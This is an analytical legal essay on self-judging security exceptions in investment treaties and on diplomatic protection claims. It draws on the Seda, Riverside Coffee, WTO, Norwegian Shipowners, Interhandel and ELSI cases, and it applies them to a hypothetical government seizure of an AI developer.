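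The table shows how the wording affects who decides. "Non-justiciable" means that no court or tribunal may review the decision. DR-CAFTA, which governed the Riverside case, is the trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

| Text | Key words | Who decides whether the measure was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GATT (1947) | "which it considers necessary", in three listed situations | The state, but trade panels decide whether a listed situation exists |
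| United States–Nicaragua (1956) and United States–Argentina (1991) | "necessary" | The court or tribunal |
| DR-CAFTA (2004) and the US model treaties (2004, 2012) | "that it considers necessary" | The state, subject to good-faith review |
| United States–Colombia (2006) | The same, plus a footnote telling tribunals to find that the exception applies | Disputed; the Seda tribunal allowed good-faith review |
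| India–Singapore (2005) and the India–Colombia declaration (2009) | Security decisions "shall be non-justiciable" | The state alone |

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The exception in the agreement between the United States and Colombia begins with "Nothing in this Agreement". These words have the largest financial effect because a measure within the exception does not breach the agreement, so the state owes nothing for it. The same is true under India's clauses.

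The clause's opening words also block a possible way around it. Many treaties promise investors "most-favoured-nation" treatment, meaning treatment as good as the host state gives investors from any other country. The investors in both cases argued that this promise entitled them to the benefits of treaties without a security exception, such as Colombia's with Switzerland and Nicaragua's with Russia. Both tribunals rejected the argument. The Riverside tribunal pointed out that "nothing in this Agreement" covers the most-favoured-nation promise too.

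The next phrase, "that it considers necessary", lets the state decide whether its action was necessary. Arbitrators therefore cannot ask whether a milder measure would have worked, one of the questions India could not answer in the Deutsche Telekom case. The Seda tribunal found that "it considers" left no doubt on this point.

The treaty does not define "its own essential security interests". According to the Seda tribunal, such an interest must be vital to the state's main functions and concern protection from threats. It need not be military, and the tribunal cited economic stability and environmental protection as examples from earlier cases and legal texts. The GATT has a closed list of situations and this clause has none, so the clause gives a state more room. The state may define its own interests, provided it does so in good faith.

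The word "for" connects the measure to the interest and gives arbitrators their main ground for review. The Riverside tribunal held that Nicaragua alone could decide whether its measures were necessary, but that the tribunal could examine whether Nicaragua had taken them *for* the protection of its security. The grammar supports this reading, since "it considers" comes directly before "necessary". A state can answer that it is also the best judge of what protects it, and both tribunals allowed for that argument by setting a low standard.

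A separate paragraph lets the state withhold any information whose disclosure it "determines to be contrary to its essential security interests". A government can therefore invoke the exception and keep the evidence for it secret.

Finally, a footnote in the agreement with Colombia says that if a state invokes the exception in an arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". American agreements with Peru, Panama and South Korea contain much the same footnote, but DR-CAFTA does not. The footnote starts with "For greater certainty", a phrase drafters use when a note explains the main text without adding to it.

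### Seda: a seized hotel site and a late defence

Angel Seda, an American, planned a luxury hotel and housing complex called Meritage near Medellín, Colombia. Before his group finished buying the land, the attorney general's office certified that no criminal case involved it. In 2014 a convicted drug trafficker, Iván López, said he had lost the land years earlier under duress, and allegedly demanded money from Seda. When negotiations failed, López complained to prosecutors, who seized the site in 2016 under Colombia's law on forfeiting criminal assets, citing irregularities in earlier transfers.

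Seda and eight other American claimants began arbitration in January 2019. Colombia called their valuation grossly exaggerated and put the maximum loss at about $7.6 million. It first mentioned the security exception in February 2022, in its last main written pleading, more than five years after the seizure.

The investors objected that a state cannot consider a measure necessary for a security interest it has not yet identified. This is a good argument, because "considers" seems to describe a judgement the state makes when it acts. Colombia also did not dispute that it had identified the security concern only shortly before that pleading. But the tribunal found no time limit in the treaty. It noted that the footnote refers to a state that invokes the exception "in an arbitral proceeding", and that an extra hearing had given the investors a chance to respond.

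Colombia's main argument was that the exception is non-justiciable, so the tribunal had to dismiss the case as soon as Colombia invoked it. The tribunal replied that the footnote requires arbitrators to make a finding, so the exception does not apply automatically. It also observed that states know how to exclude review when they want to. Colombia had signed a declaration with India in 2009 that explicitly made security decisions non-justiciable. The arbitrators were unwilling to give states what they called "an omnipotent tool" without such wording.

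Colombia argued in the alternative that the exception removed the tribunal's jurisdiction. The arbitrators rejected this for largely the same reasons, adding that the state's power to decide what is necessary did not stop them from deciding whether they had jurisdiction. They accepted Colombia's last argument, that they could review its use of the exception but only lightly.

The investors argued that the exception only stops a tribunal from ordering a state to withdraw a measure, and that the state must still pay for the damage. That reading would have made the clause much less useful as cover for a seizure, but the tribunal found nothing in the text to support it. The Riverside tribunal later rejected the same argument.

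The United States, the other party to the treaty, took part in the case and supported Colombia against the American investors. Its representative said that the United States expects its partners to invoke the exception in good faith, but that only the governments may check whether they have. American negotiators had told the Colombians during the treaty talks that invoking the exception was "not subject to court review". The tribunal considered this statement good evidence of what one of the two governments had intended. It did not treat their shared position in the arbitration as a binding agreement on the treaty's meaning, because Colombia had changed its argument during the case and only gradually adopted the American view. The arbitrators also worried that it would be unfair to investors if two governments could settle the meaning of a clause after a claim had begun.

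The tribunal asked whether Colombia had identified its security interest in good faith and whether the seizure had a plausible connection to it. Colombia relied on the fight against organised crime, money laundering and drug trafficking, which the tribunal accepted as essential given the country's history. The evidence about the land's previous owners made the connection plausible. The tribunal did not decide whether Seda's group had bought the land honestly, because that question was still before the Colombian courts.

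IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception* reports that the tribunal therefore dismissed the claims without deciding whether Colombia had treated the investors lawfully. The investors received no compensation, paid their own lawyers and bore half of the $1.9 million cost of the proceedings.

Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2025) criticises the tribunal for overriding the plain meaning of the footnote because it feared abuse. This criticism is persuasive, because the tribunal applied the test it would presumably have applied without the footnote, so the footnote had no effect. The article also objects that the arbitrators examined the history of the land's ownership after promising to stay out of the merits. This is less convincing, because a tribunal can hardly judge whether a connection is plausible without looking at some facts. Other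 arbitrators could read the footnote as the United States does, in which case an investor would lose as soon as the state invoked the exception.

How easily Colombia met the test should worry investors more. Prosecutors had used an ordinary criminal procedure, which the state reclassified as a national security matter years later. If that is enough, a government could describe many kinds of law enforcement as national security matters.

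### How trade panels applied similar words

The plausibility test comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the GATT and appoints panels to hear disputes between its members. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia answered that the panel had no power to review its security measures.

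The panel disagreed. It held that "it considers" does not extend to the three listed situations, so a panel must establish objectively whether one of them exists, such as an emergency in international relations. The state may generally define its own security interests, but it must describe them well enough "to demonstrate their veracity", and its measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility". Russia won under this test. It had said little about the emergency, but the breakdown in its relations with Ukraine since 2014 was public knowledge. The panel added that a state must be more specific the further its emergency is from armed conflict.

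A measure can fail the test even when the emergency is real, as a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia shows. After Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began showing programmes that the Qatari company beIN owned or had licensed. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that the rift could plausibly explain why Saudi Arabia prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not accept that the rift explained Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, since prosecuting them would have required no dealings with Qatar.

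The United States lost a series of similar cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged the steel and aluminium tariffs it had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The United States argued that the panels could not review its decision. According to Wolters Kluwer, every panel rejected this argument, as did another in a dispute over labels of origin. In December 2022 the steel panels found that there was no war or comparable emergency. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so the rulings never became binding.

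The steel rulings would help an investor only a little. The United States lost because the GATT allows security measures only in listed situations. The clause in American investment treaties has no such list. The tariffs might well have survived under it, because a government can plausibly say that its armed forces need a domestic steel industry.

### Riverside Coffee: an exception with an end date

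Riverside, a Kansas company, owned Hacienda Santa Fé, an avocado and forestry plantation in northern Nicaragua. Protests and violence spread through the country from April 2018, and the government later put the number of dead at 198. In late May President Daniel Ortega ordered the police to stay in their barracks. Armed men invaded the plantation in June. Many were former Contras, members of the rebel force at the centre of the 1986 ICJ case, and they said the government had promised them the land under a 1990 peace agreement.

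Ortega's order ended in late July. The authorities persuaded the occupiers to leave on 11 August, but many came back within a week, and the police did not remove the last of them until August 2021. Riverside first claimed $644 million and later reduced this to $241 million, plus $45 million for moral damage. The tribunal did not accept that the invaders had acted for the state, so it had to decide whether the government had done too little to protect the plantation, or had later expropriated it.

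Nicaragua relied on the security exception and, unlike Colombia, accepted that the tribunal could review its good faith. The arbitrators' review had a procedural part and a substantive part. The procedural part was whether the state had invoked the exception "in due time", so that other governments and their investors knew that the treaty did not cover the measures. The substantive part was whether the measures had a reasonable or plausible connection to the state's security interests. Riverside also wanted the test to cover whether the measures were proportionate to the threat, but the arbitrators did not include this.

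Ortega's order to keep the police in barracks passed both parts. He had announced it on national television without mentioning the treaty, which the arbitrators considered sufficient notice, and it was a plausible way to reduce violence during nationwide unrest. Nicaragua had wanted the exception to cover all its dealings with the occupiers until 2021, but the exception no longer applied after July because, by Nicaragua's own account, the unrest had subsided by then.

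EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* regards this as a stricter form of good-faith review. DR-CAFTA does not require notice, whereas the investment treaty between Japan and South Korea does. The tribunal also held that the exception stopped applying in July, although it acknowledged that the country had remained tense until the end of the year. This time limit is easier to defend than a duty to invoke the exception promptly, because a measure cannot plausibly protect a country from a danger that has passed. The duty is hard to find in the text, and the Seda tribunal had decided that there was none, though it relied partly on a footnote that DR-CAFTA lacks.

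Riverside still lost. The treaty did not apply to the invasion itself or to the first weeks of the occupation. For the later period, the state owed only police protection that was reasonable in the circumstances. The arbitrators accepted that the authorities could have acted faster, but found that Riverside had made no effort to recover the land between August 2018 and August 2020. An investor that wants to rely on a treaty should therefore protest early and in writing.

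The tribunal also rejected the expropriation claim. In December 2021 a court had made the state custodian of the plantation for two years, and it renewed the measure in 2024. Riverside called this a seizure, but its Nicaraguan subsidiary remained the registered owner and the court described its order as a temporary protective measure. The arbitrators found no substantial deprivation. They ordered Riverside to pay $8.24 million towards Nicaragua's costs.

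Part of the award supports the idea that treaty claims influence governments. Progress on removing the occupiers had stalled in 2019 and 2020. According to the ICSID award, Nicaragua "was prompted to action only after" Riverside had given notice of its claim and filed for arbitration. The occupiers were gone within five months of the filing. But the government gave up little by returning a plantation to its owner, and had never disputed that the land was private.

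### Who should judge a state's security

Governments have reasonable arguments for self-judging clauses. Unlike arbitrators, they hold the intelligence behind security decisions and answer to voters for the consequences. A state may refuse arbitration altogether, so it may also accept arbitration with an exception that nobody else can review. The Seda tribunal agreed in principle and asked only that states make such an exception clear.

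Critics answer that such an exception makes the rest of the treaty almost worthless when an investor needs it most. The tribunal in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*, which decided mostly in the state's favour, warned that a state could use the exception to withdraw a dispute from arbitration it had agreed to. The problem had already arisen in trade law in 1986, after the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua. A GATT panel asked how member states could prevent misuse of the exception if only the state invoking it could interpret it. The members never adopted the panel's report.

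Most international judges and arbitrators have compromised by reviewing whether a state invoked a self-judging clause in good faith. The ICJ did this in 2008, after France relied on such a clause to refuse to send Djibouti a judicial file. The American position also leaves some room for good faith. When the State Department submitted a treaty with Azerbaijan for approval in 2000, it described the security clause as self-judging but said each side would expect the other to apply it in good faith. The disagreement is about whether an investor can ask a tribunal to enforce that expectation.

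William Burke-White, Nicaragua's legal expert in Riverside, divided good faith into two questions: whether the state had acted honestly, and whether it had a reasonable basis for invoking the clause. The plausibility test deals mainly with the second. That is a serious weakness where a seizure may be pretextual, because a competent government will choose a plausible pretext. For example, the test would miss a state that seized a company with a real security problem because the owner supported the opposition.

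### A classified finding that an AI model is dangerous

Suppose a government takes control of an AI developer and announces that, according to its intelligence service, the developer's newest model can disable power grids. The finding is classified. A foreign shareholder then brings a claim under a treaty with a self-judging clause.

Under the Seda test the government would probably win. Controlling the company that holds the model is a plausible way to protect the power supply. The shareholder could not argue that tighter security or a ban on release would have been enough, because the state decides what is necessary. If the clause applied, the shareholder would get no compensation, even if the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the government intended to keep it.

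Neither tribunal had to deal with a secret finding. Colombia could point to the history of the land, and the unrest in Nicaragua was widely known. A tribunal cannot force a government to produce a classified report, but if it accepted the mere statement that one exists, a government could justify any seizure. A tribunal could instead follow the panel in the Russian case, which required a state to describe its interest well enough to show that it is genuine. A government could say who tested the model, when, and what kind of attack the model could carry out, without revealing how. Published tests by outside researchers might support or contradict this account. If the government refused to give even an outline, a tribunal would have good reason to doubt its good faith.

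The Riverside test would also require the government to give notice that it was acting for security reasons. A public announcement would satisfy this requirement, but a secret order might not, especially if foreign shareholders learned the reason only in the arbitration. The test would also limit the exception to the time the danger lasted. A finding about one model could become outdated once other companies released models with the same abilities, or once the developer had fixed the problem. After that, the government would need a new justification for keeping control of the company, or the treaty would apply again.

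Nicaragua's custodian arrangement would not be a safe model for a government that wanted to take over a developer while leaving the shares with their owners and calling its control temporary. The Nicaraguan order was meant to protect the plantation from third parties, and Nicaragua said it had repeatedly invited Riverside to take the plantation back, whereas a takeover would shut the owners out.

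Evidence of bad faith would have to come mainly from the government's conduct before and around the seizure, such as earlier political threats. If a minister had threatened to take over the company because its chatbot criticised the government, and the security finding appeared a few months later, the timing would suggest that officials had gone looking for a reason to seize it. Threats alone would probably not be enough under the plausibility test, because the model could be dangerous whatever the minister's motives, but they would carry more weight under a test of honesty.

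The case would be much stronger if other evidence fitted with the threats. Records might show that officials had decided on the takeover before they asked for the finding, or that the government's own testers had recently cleared the model. The government might have left alone a friendlier developer with an equally capable model. It might also have offered to drop the matter if the company changed its chatbot's political answers or removed its chief executive. Such an offer would be particularly damaging because neither change would make a power grid safer, which would suggest that the government itself did not believe in the danger.

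If a treaty has the footnote and the arbitrators read it as the United States does, they would not consider any of this evidence. The Seda tribunal asked the American representative what an investor could do if a state invoked the exception arbitrarily. She suggested the investor could turn to its own government, but said she did not have "a specific process or avenue in mind".

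## Claims by foreign governments: Norwegian ships, General Aniline and a factory in Palermo

The American representative in the Seda case suggested that investors could turn to their own government. Most investors had to do this before treaties let them sue for themselves. The home government makes the claim in its own name, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. This still matters to investors from countries such as Japan and Germany, whose companies have no treaty right to take the United States to arbitration.

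Norway, Switzerland and the United States each brought a claim against a democracy that had taken private property in wartime or to deal with a local crisis. Norway won about $12 million. Switzerland lost because its company was still suing in the American courts. The United States lost against Italy even though the Italian authorities had annulled the requisition.

### The home government decides

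Under international law, a state that mistreats a foreign investor also injures the investor's home state, and the claim belongs to the home state. Its government decides whether to bring the claim, which arguments to use and when to settle. The ICJ confirmed this in 1970 in *Barcelona Traction*. A government may refuse to bring a claim because the case is weak, but also because it depends on the host state for military protection or the two states are negotiating a trade agreement.

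Governments also settle for sums that the investors might have refused. In 1979 the United States accepted $80.5 million from China for property that the Communist government had taken decades earlier, although an American commission had valued the claims at about $197 million. Customary international law does not clearly require a government to pass the money on to the investors, though most do.

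The rule on exhausting local remedies requires the investor to try the host state's own courts first, unless they offer no realistic prospect of a remedy. Investment treaties usually relax or drop this rule, which is one reason investors prefer them.

A further obstacle comes from *Barcelona Traction*, in which Belgium sued Spain over the ruin of an electricity company incorporated in Canada whose shareholders were mostly Belgian. The court held that only Canada, which had stopped pursuing the case, could claim for harm to the company. The shareholders' home state can claim only if the host state has violated the shareholders' own rights, for example by taking their shares. Customary law would therefore give foreign shareholders' governments a claim if the US government took their shares in an American AI developer, but not if it seized the developer's models and computers.

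### Norway and the ships of 1917

During the First World War, Norwegian shipowners ordered many ships from American yards. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and on 15 June Congress authorised the president to requisition ships under construction and the contracts for building them. The act required "just compensation", which the president would set. An owner who thought the sum too low could take three quarters of it and sue for the rest.

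The president delegated this power over unfinished ships to the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government-owned company. On 3 and 4 August 1917 it sent telegrams to almost all American shipyards requisitioning every ship under construction above 2,500 tons, 437 steel vessels in all. Norway sent a mission to Washington under the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen. It proposed a voluntary agreement to put the ships at the American government's disposal for the war and six months afterwards. The chairman of the US Shipping Board refused on 6 October, and in December he told Nansen that the United States had taken the ships "completely and permanently".

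The owners then waited years for their money. Norway formally claimed $15.6 million in December 1919. More than six months later, its minister in Washington, Helmer Bryn, complained in *The Norwegian Minister (Bryn) to the Secretary of State* that he had received no reply. The two governments agreed to arbitrate in June 1921.

To get that agreement, Norway had to promise not to raise its best argument. A treaty clause dating from 1783 forbade either country to seize the other's ships or goods for "any public or private purpose whatever". The Norwegian owners were not parties to the case, but an investor with its own right to arbitrate could have relied on the clause.

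Before the tribunal, the American government accepted that it owed compensation but offered only $2.7 million for 15 claims. It argued that it had taken ships and materials, and that the building contracts were separate property that it had not taken. Excluding the contracts would have greatly reduced the compensation. Ships had become scarce, so a contract for early delivery at an old price was valuable even before work began, and the yard never laid a keel for three of the ships.

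The arbitrators rejected this argument. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), the Fleet Corporation's own letter to the yards listed the contracts among the things it was requisitioning. The corporation had ordered the builders to accept no further payments from the owners and to transfer title to the government. It had also kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the Norwegians had already paid in instalments. The tribunal concluded that, whatever officials had intended, the United States had taken the contracts "both in fact and in law".

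The arbitrators did not object to the emergency legislation and accepted that the government had acted in good faith and for public use in 1917, but they blamed the officials who applied the law for failing to pay. They also found no sufficient reason to keep the ships after the Treaty of Versailles was signed in June 1919, since the Fleet Corporation had begun returning other ships to their owners months earlier. The tribunal thus put a time limit on an emergency measure, as the Riverside tribunal did more than a century later.

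On 13 October 1922 the tribunal awarded Norway $11,995,000, including five years' interest. That was about four and a half times the American offer and about two thirds of the $18 million, including interest, that Norway wanted. The owners received $205,000 for each of the three ships that the yard never began, compared with the $22,260 that the United States had offered. Later tribunals have often cited the case for the principle that a state can expropriate contract rights as well as physical things.

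The same reasoning would matter if a government seized an AI developer, whose value depends heavily on its contracts with customers and suppliers of computing power. The government could not claim that it had taken only the servers and owed only their price. Foreign companies that had paid in advance for computing capacity or access to a model might also have lost property, even if they held no shares in the developer.

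### How the United States paid under protest

The American arbitrator, Chandler Anderson, refused to attend the announcement of the award and wrote that his colleagues had exceeded their authority. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then had to advise President Harding on whether to pay. His letter (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to President Harding*) is an unusually frank record of a powerful government deciding whether to obey a ruling it disliked.

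Hughes called the award "confused, poorly reasoned" and complained that it did not explain how the arbitrators had arrived at the sums. He also thought they had no right to decide when the American emergency had ended. In his view, the United States could keep the property as long as it liked if it paid for it. But he doubted that another tribunal would declare the award void, and he recommended payment.

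Hughes thought that refusing to pay would damage the country's prestige and its influence when it wanted other states to respect arbitral decisions. Interest on the award was also accumulating. He worried that if the United States overturned the award, Norway would be free to raise the old treaty clause, because the American government had told Spain in 1896 that a similar clause forbade Spain to take American property in Cuba even if it paid compensation.

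The Auckland Star's *Commandeered Ships* (1923) reported that the United States paid about $12.24 million in February 1923. In an accompanying note, the United States refused to treat the award as a precedent. Its main objection was that the award placed a heavier burden on a government for requisitioning neutral foreigners' property than for requisitioning its own citizens' property. Norway's chargé d'affaires, Daniel Steen, replied politely in *The Norwegian Chargé (Steen) to the Secretary of State* that it was for any later tribunal to decide the award's value as a precedent.

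The Norwegian claim succeeded, though it took more than five years. It succeeded partly because the United States had agreed in advance to treat the decision as final, the war was over, and the sum was affordable. Hughes also cared about arbitration as an institution. The Norwegian government had protested before Congress passed the law, but this did not stop the requisition in 1917. Many of Hughes's arguments would have been much less persuasive to a government that did not care about its reputation for keeping such agreements.

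### General Aniline & Film

General Aniline & Film made dyes, chemicals and photographic materials in the United States. In 1942 the American government took almost all its shares under the Trading with the Enemy Act, saying that they really belonged to the German chemical group IG Farben. Most of the shares were in the name of a Swiss company later known as Interhandel. IG Farben had controlled this company until 1940, when the two cut their formal ties. The dispute was over whether the separation was genuine or a disguise to protect the shares from wartime seizure.

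Switzerland blocked Interhandel's property while investigating the company. A Swiss review body decided in 1948 that Interhandel was Swiss, but the United States did not accept this. Interhandel sued in the American courts, which ordered it to produce records held by a Swiss bank. The Swiss government, which was defending Interhandel abroad, prevented it from handing over many of them because of Swiss secrecy laws, and the courts dismissed the suit.

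By early 1957 the State Department had told the Swiss that Interhandel's loss was final. Switzerland asked the ICJ that October to order the United States to return the assets or submit the dispute to arbitration or conciliation. It relied on general declarations by both countries accepting the court's jurisdiction.

The American declaration of 1946 excluded disputes about matters within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States "as determined by the United States of America". This exclusion, called the Connally reservation after the senator who proposed it, let the American government decide, even after another state had sued, that a dispute was outside the court's jurisdiction. In this case the United States declared that selling the shares was a domestic matter. The self-judging clauses in recent investment treaties work in a similar way but apply only to security matters.

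The reservation also worked against the United States, because jurisdiction under these declarations is reciprocal and a state it sued could invoke the same reservation. Norway had already defeated a French claim in 1957 by invoking a similar reservation in France's own declaration. In 1960 the United States dropped a case against Bulgaria, which had shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, after Bulgaria invoked the Connally reservation.

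In *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*, Switzerland first asked the International Court of Justice to block the sale of the shares while the case was pending. The Court saw no need for such an order after the United States indicated that no sale was imminent.

On 21 March 1959 the court dismissed the application by nine votes to six because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in the American courts. The US Supreme Court had agreed to hear the company's appeal only days after Switzerland applied to the ICJ. In June 1958 the Supreme Court revived the lawsuit, holding that the lower courts should not have dismissed it merely because Swiss law prevented the company from producing the records. The State Department had earlier said that the case was over, but the ICJ did not regard this as decisive.

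Because of this result, the majority did not have to decide whether the Connally reservation was valid. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht, who dissented, thought that a state which reserves the right to judge its own obligations has not accepted any. In his view the whole American declaration was therefore void, which would also have ended the Swiss case.

The rule on local remedies is sensible where a domestic court might still correct the wrong. But it can also keep a dispute from international judges for as long as domestic proceedings last. By 1959 Interhandel had been in the American courts for more than ten years, during which the US government controlled General Aniline.

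The two sides settled in 1963, before any court had decided who owned the shares. The government sold the company to investors in 1965 for roughly $330 million. Interhandel received about $120 million, and the government kept most of the rest. The American suspicion that the Swiss company was a front for IG Farben may have been correct, but the settlement did not resolve it. A foreign holding company that a government suspected of fronting for a hostile state could expect similar treatment today. If the company it owned were an AI developer, none of the developer's original assets would last through 23 years of government control.

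### The requisition in Palermo

Elettronica Sicula, or ELSI, made electronic components in Palermo and had just under 900 workers. The American company Raytheon owned it outright, partly through a subsidiary. ELSI had never paid a dividend, and in March 1968 Raytheon decided to close it and sell its assets in an orderly way to pay its creditors. ELSI sent dismissal letters on 29 March. On 1 April the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant for six months.

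According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989), workers occupied the factory, and ELSI filed for bankruptcy on 26 April, blaming the requisition. It had also appealed to the prefect, the central government's representative in the province, who took 16 months to annul the order. Meanwhile, ELTEL, a subsidiary of the Italian state holding company IRI, acquired the plant. A Palermo appeal court later awarded damages for the lost use of the factory, but the creditors' claims left nothing for the shareholders.

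The United States sued Italy before a five-judge chamber of the ICJ in 1987, under the two countries' 1948 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation and a 1951 supplement. Italy objected that Raytheon itself had never sued in the Italian courts. The judges unanimously rejected this objection. They held that the local remedies rule applied although the treaty did not mention it. But ELSI and its bankruptcy trustee had already put the substance of the complaint to the Italian authorities and courts, and Italy had not shown that any other remedy clearly remained.

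On the merits, the United States lost by four votes to one. The treaty gave American companies the right to "control and manage" their Italian businesses. The judges accepted that a requisition normally takes away much of this right, and that an act can breach the treaty even if it complies with domestic law. But they doubted that Raytheon could still have carried out its plan on the day of the requisition. The banks had not agreed to wait for their money or to accept half of it, and ELSI had too little cash to pay a full week's wages. The judges therefore could not conclude that the requisition, rather than ELSI's finances, had deprived Raytheon of control.

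The 1951 supplement also banned "arbitrary or discriminatory measures". The Americans argued that the order must have been arbitrary because the prefect had annulled it and the appeal court had called it a typical excess of power. In *Case Concerning Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989), the International Court of Justice chamber replied that an unlawful act is not necessarily arbitrary, since otherwise every official decision that a higher authority overturned would breach international law. It defined an arbitrary act as "a wilful disregard of due process of law", one that shocks or at least surprises a sense of what is legally proper.

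The mayor's order did not meet this description. He had cited his reasons and the law that gave him the power, and the owners appealed successfully. He faced the sudden dismissal of some 800 workers, so it was not unreasonable for him to try something, even if it could not work. The prefect had found that the mayor acted partly because the local press was criticising the authorities, and that he mainly wanted to show he was dealing with the problem. The judges thought it understandable that an elected official would respond to public pressure.

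That part of the decision is important for pretextual seizures. One of Italy's own officials had found that the mayor had a political motive, and this made no difference to the outcome. The motive was also fairly innocent, since the mayor wanted to look active in a real crisis. Italy would have had a harder case to defend if he had requisitioned the plant to punish Raytheon for its politics. But the American lawyers expressly told the chamber that they were not alleging a conspiracy to transfer the factory to IRI, so the judges had little reason to look for a hidden purpose. A home government may be reluctant to accuse a friendly state of lying, even when its investor would.

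*Dissenting opinion of Judge Schwebel* accepted the majority's definition of arbitrariness but concluded that the requisition order was arbitrary under it. The prefect had found that the requisition could not achieve any of its purposes, and the mayor had never paid the compensation that the order promised. Schwebel also argued that Raytheon had ample money to support an orderly sale. This is persuasive, since the chamber accepted that Raytheon was ready to provide the cash.

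A government that took over an AI developer by a reasoned order, under an existing law and with a right of appeal, would have a good defence against a claim that it acted arbitrarily, even if its own courts later annulled the order. It could also use the argument about ELSI's finances against a developer that was spending more than it earned. If the developer needed new investment within months, the government could argue that the company would have failed or changed owners anyway. To rebut this, a foreign government would need evidence that investors were still willing to fund the company.

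### Friendship treaties that still lead to the court

Switzerland could not bring a case like Interhandel's today, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case was pending. To sue the United States there, a country now needs a treaty in which the United States has agreed to go to the court. The most useful of these for investors are the friendship treaties of the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s.

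The United States signed treaties of this kind with Japan in 1953, Germany in 1954, and the Netherlands and South Korea in 1956. Other countries whose treaties have such a clause include Italy, France, Israel, Denmark and Belgium. As far as is publicly known, these treaties remain in force. Under their standard clause, a dispute over the treaty's interpretation or application goes to the ICJ if diplomacy has not settled it, unless the two governments agree on another method. Some of America's closest partners, such as Britain and Canada, have no comparable treaty.

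The treaties give foreign investors much of the protection that a modern investment treaty does. They forbid taking property without prompt and just compensation, and the treaties with Japan and Germany extend this protection to interests that investors hold indirectly. A foreign shareholder can argue that it had such an interest in the seized company's property, which helps to avoid the result in *Barcelona Traction*. The ELSI chamber was willing to hear a claim for Raytheon as a shareholder, although Judge Shigeru Oda argued that the 1948 treaty was never meant to increase shareholders' rights. The right to control and manage a business would be of little help to minority investors.

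The treaties with Japan and Germany also forbid "unreasonable or discriminatory measures" that impair an investor's rights. The Italian supplement used "arbitrary" instead of "unreasonable". The difference may matter a great deal, because the ICJ has since interpreted "unreasonable" as a standard that is easier to meet than "arbitrary".

Their security clauses have the same older wording as the 1956 treaty with Nicaragua, so the ICJ can decide for itself whether a measure was necessary. It did so in 2003 in *Oil Platforms*, which concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s. The court found the attacks were not necessary to protect American security, but it rejected Iran's claim because they had not interfered with the trade the treaty protected.

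If the United States seized an AI developer, a Japanese shareholder such as SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, could thus not sue for itself, unlike an investor covered by a modern treaty. But if Japan sued, the United States would have to prove that the seizure was necessary. An investor from Colombia could start a case without its government, but would lose it if the United States invoked the self-judging clause.

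Another paragraph of the same article covers measures that regulate arms production or trade in supplies for the military. It does not contain the word "necessary", so an American government might prefer to invoke this paragraph if the developer worked for the Pentagon. But taking over a company that mostly sells chatbots and programming tools would be hard to describe as regulating the arms trade, and the ICJ has read a similar clause narrowly.

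### Certain Iranian Assets

The court's most recent decision on an American friendship treaty came on 30 March 2023, in *Certain Iranian Assets*. American courts had ordered Iran to pay billions of dollars to victims of attacks that they linked to the Iranian state, including the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Congress and the president had let the victims collect from Iranian state-owned companies, including banks, that were not parties to those lawsuits. Iran sued in 2016 under a 1955 friendship treaty.

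The United States again argued that the companies had not exhausted local remedies. The judges rejected this because the companies had no reasonable prospect of success in American courts, which must follow a later act of Congress even where it conflicts with an earlier treaty. If Congress passed a special law to seize an AI developer and barred claims under it, a foreign government might not have to wait through years of American litigation, as Switzerland had to. It probably would have to wait if the ordinary courts remained open to claims for compensation.

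The court held that the American measures were unreasonable and that some amounted to expropriation without compensation. It considered a measure unreasonable if it serves no legitimate public purpose, if it has no appropriate relationship to that purpose, or if the harm is manifestly excessive. Under the last part of this test, a tribunal could consider whether the government needed to take over a whole company to deal with one dangerous model. The mayor of Palermo's order might have failed the second part, because it could not achieve its aim.

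The judges also rejected the security defence. They allowed the United States some discretion but required it to show that its measures were necessary, and held that its assertions alone were not enough. This is much stricter than the Seda tribunal's plausibility test.

Iran still lost the most valuable part of its case. About $1.75 billion of the assets belonged to its central bank, and the judges held by ten votes to five that the bank was not a "company" under the treaty, because it had been carrying out a sovereign function. Sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI developers might face a similar objection, but it would need a better argument, because buying shares for profit is ordinary commercial activity. The court told the two governments to negotiate compensation for the remaining breaches and said either could ask the judges to set the amount if they had not agreed within two years.

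The United States had meanwhile left the treaty. It gave notice in October 2018, on the day the ICJ ordered it to lift some sanctions on humanitarian goods in a separate Iranian case. The termination took effect a year later and did not end the cases Iran had already brought. The United States can also end its treaties with Japan and Germany on one year's notice. An American government planning a seizure could therefore avoid them, but only by giving notice a year in advance, which would alert the investors.

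### Enforcing a judgment

Members of the United Nations promise to comply with ICJ judgments in their own cases. If a state does not comply, the other party can ask the Security Council to act, but the United States has a veto there. It used the veto in October 1986 to block a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government in Managua dropped the claim in 1991.

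American courts will not necessarily enforce a judgment either. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had breached its duty to inform 51 Mexicans on death row of their right to consular help, and required a review of their cases. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the judgment did not bind American courts without an act of Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

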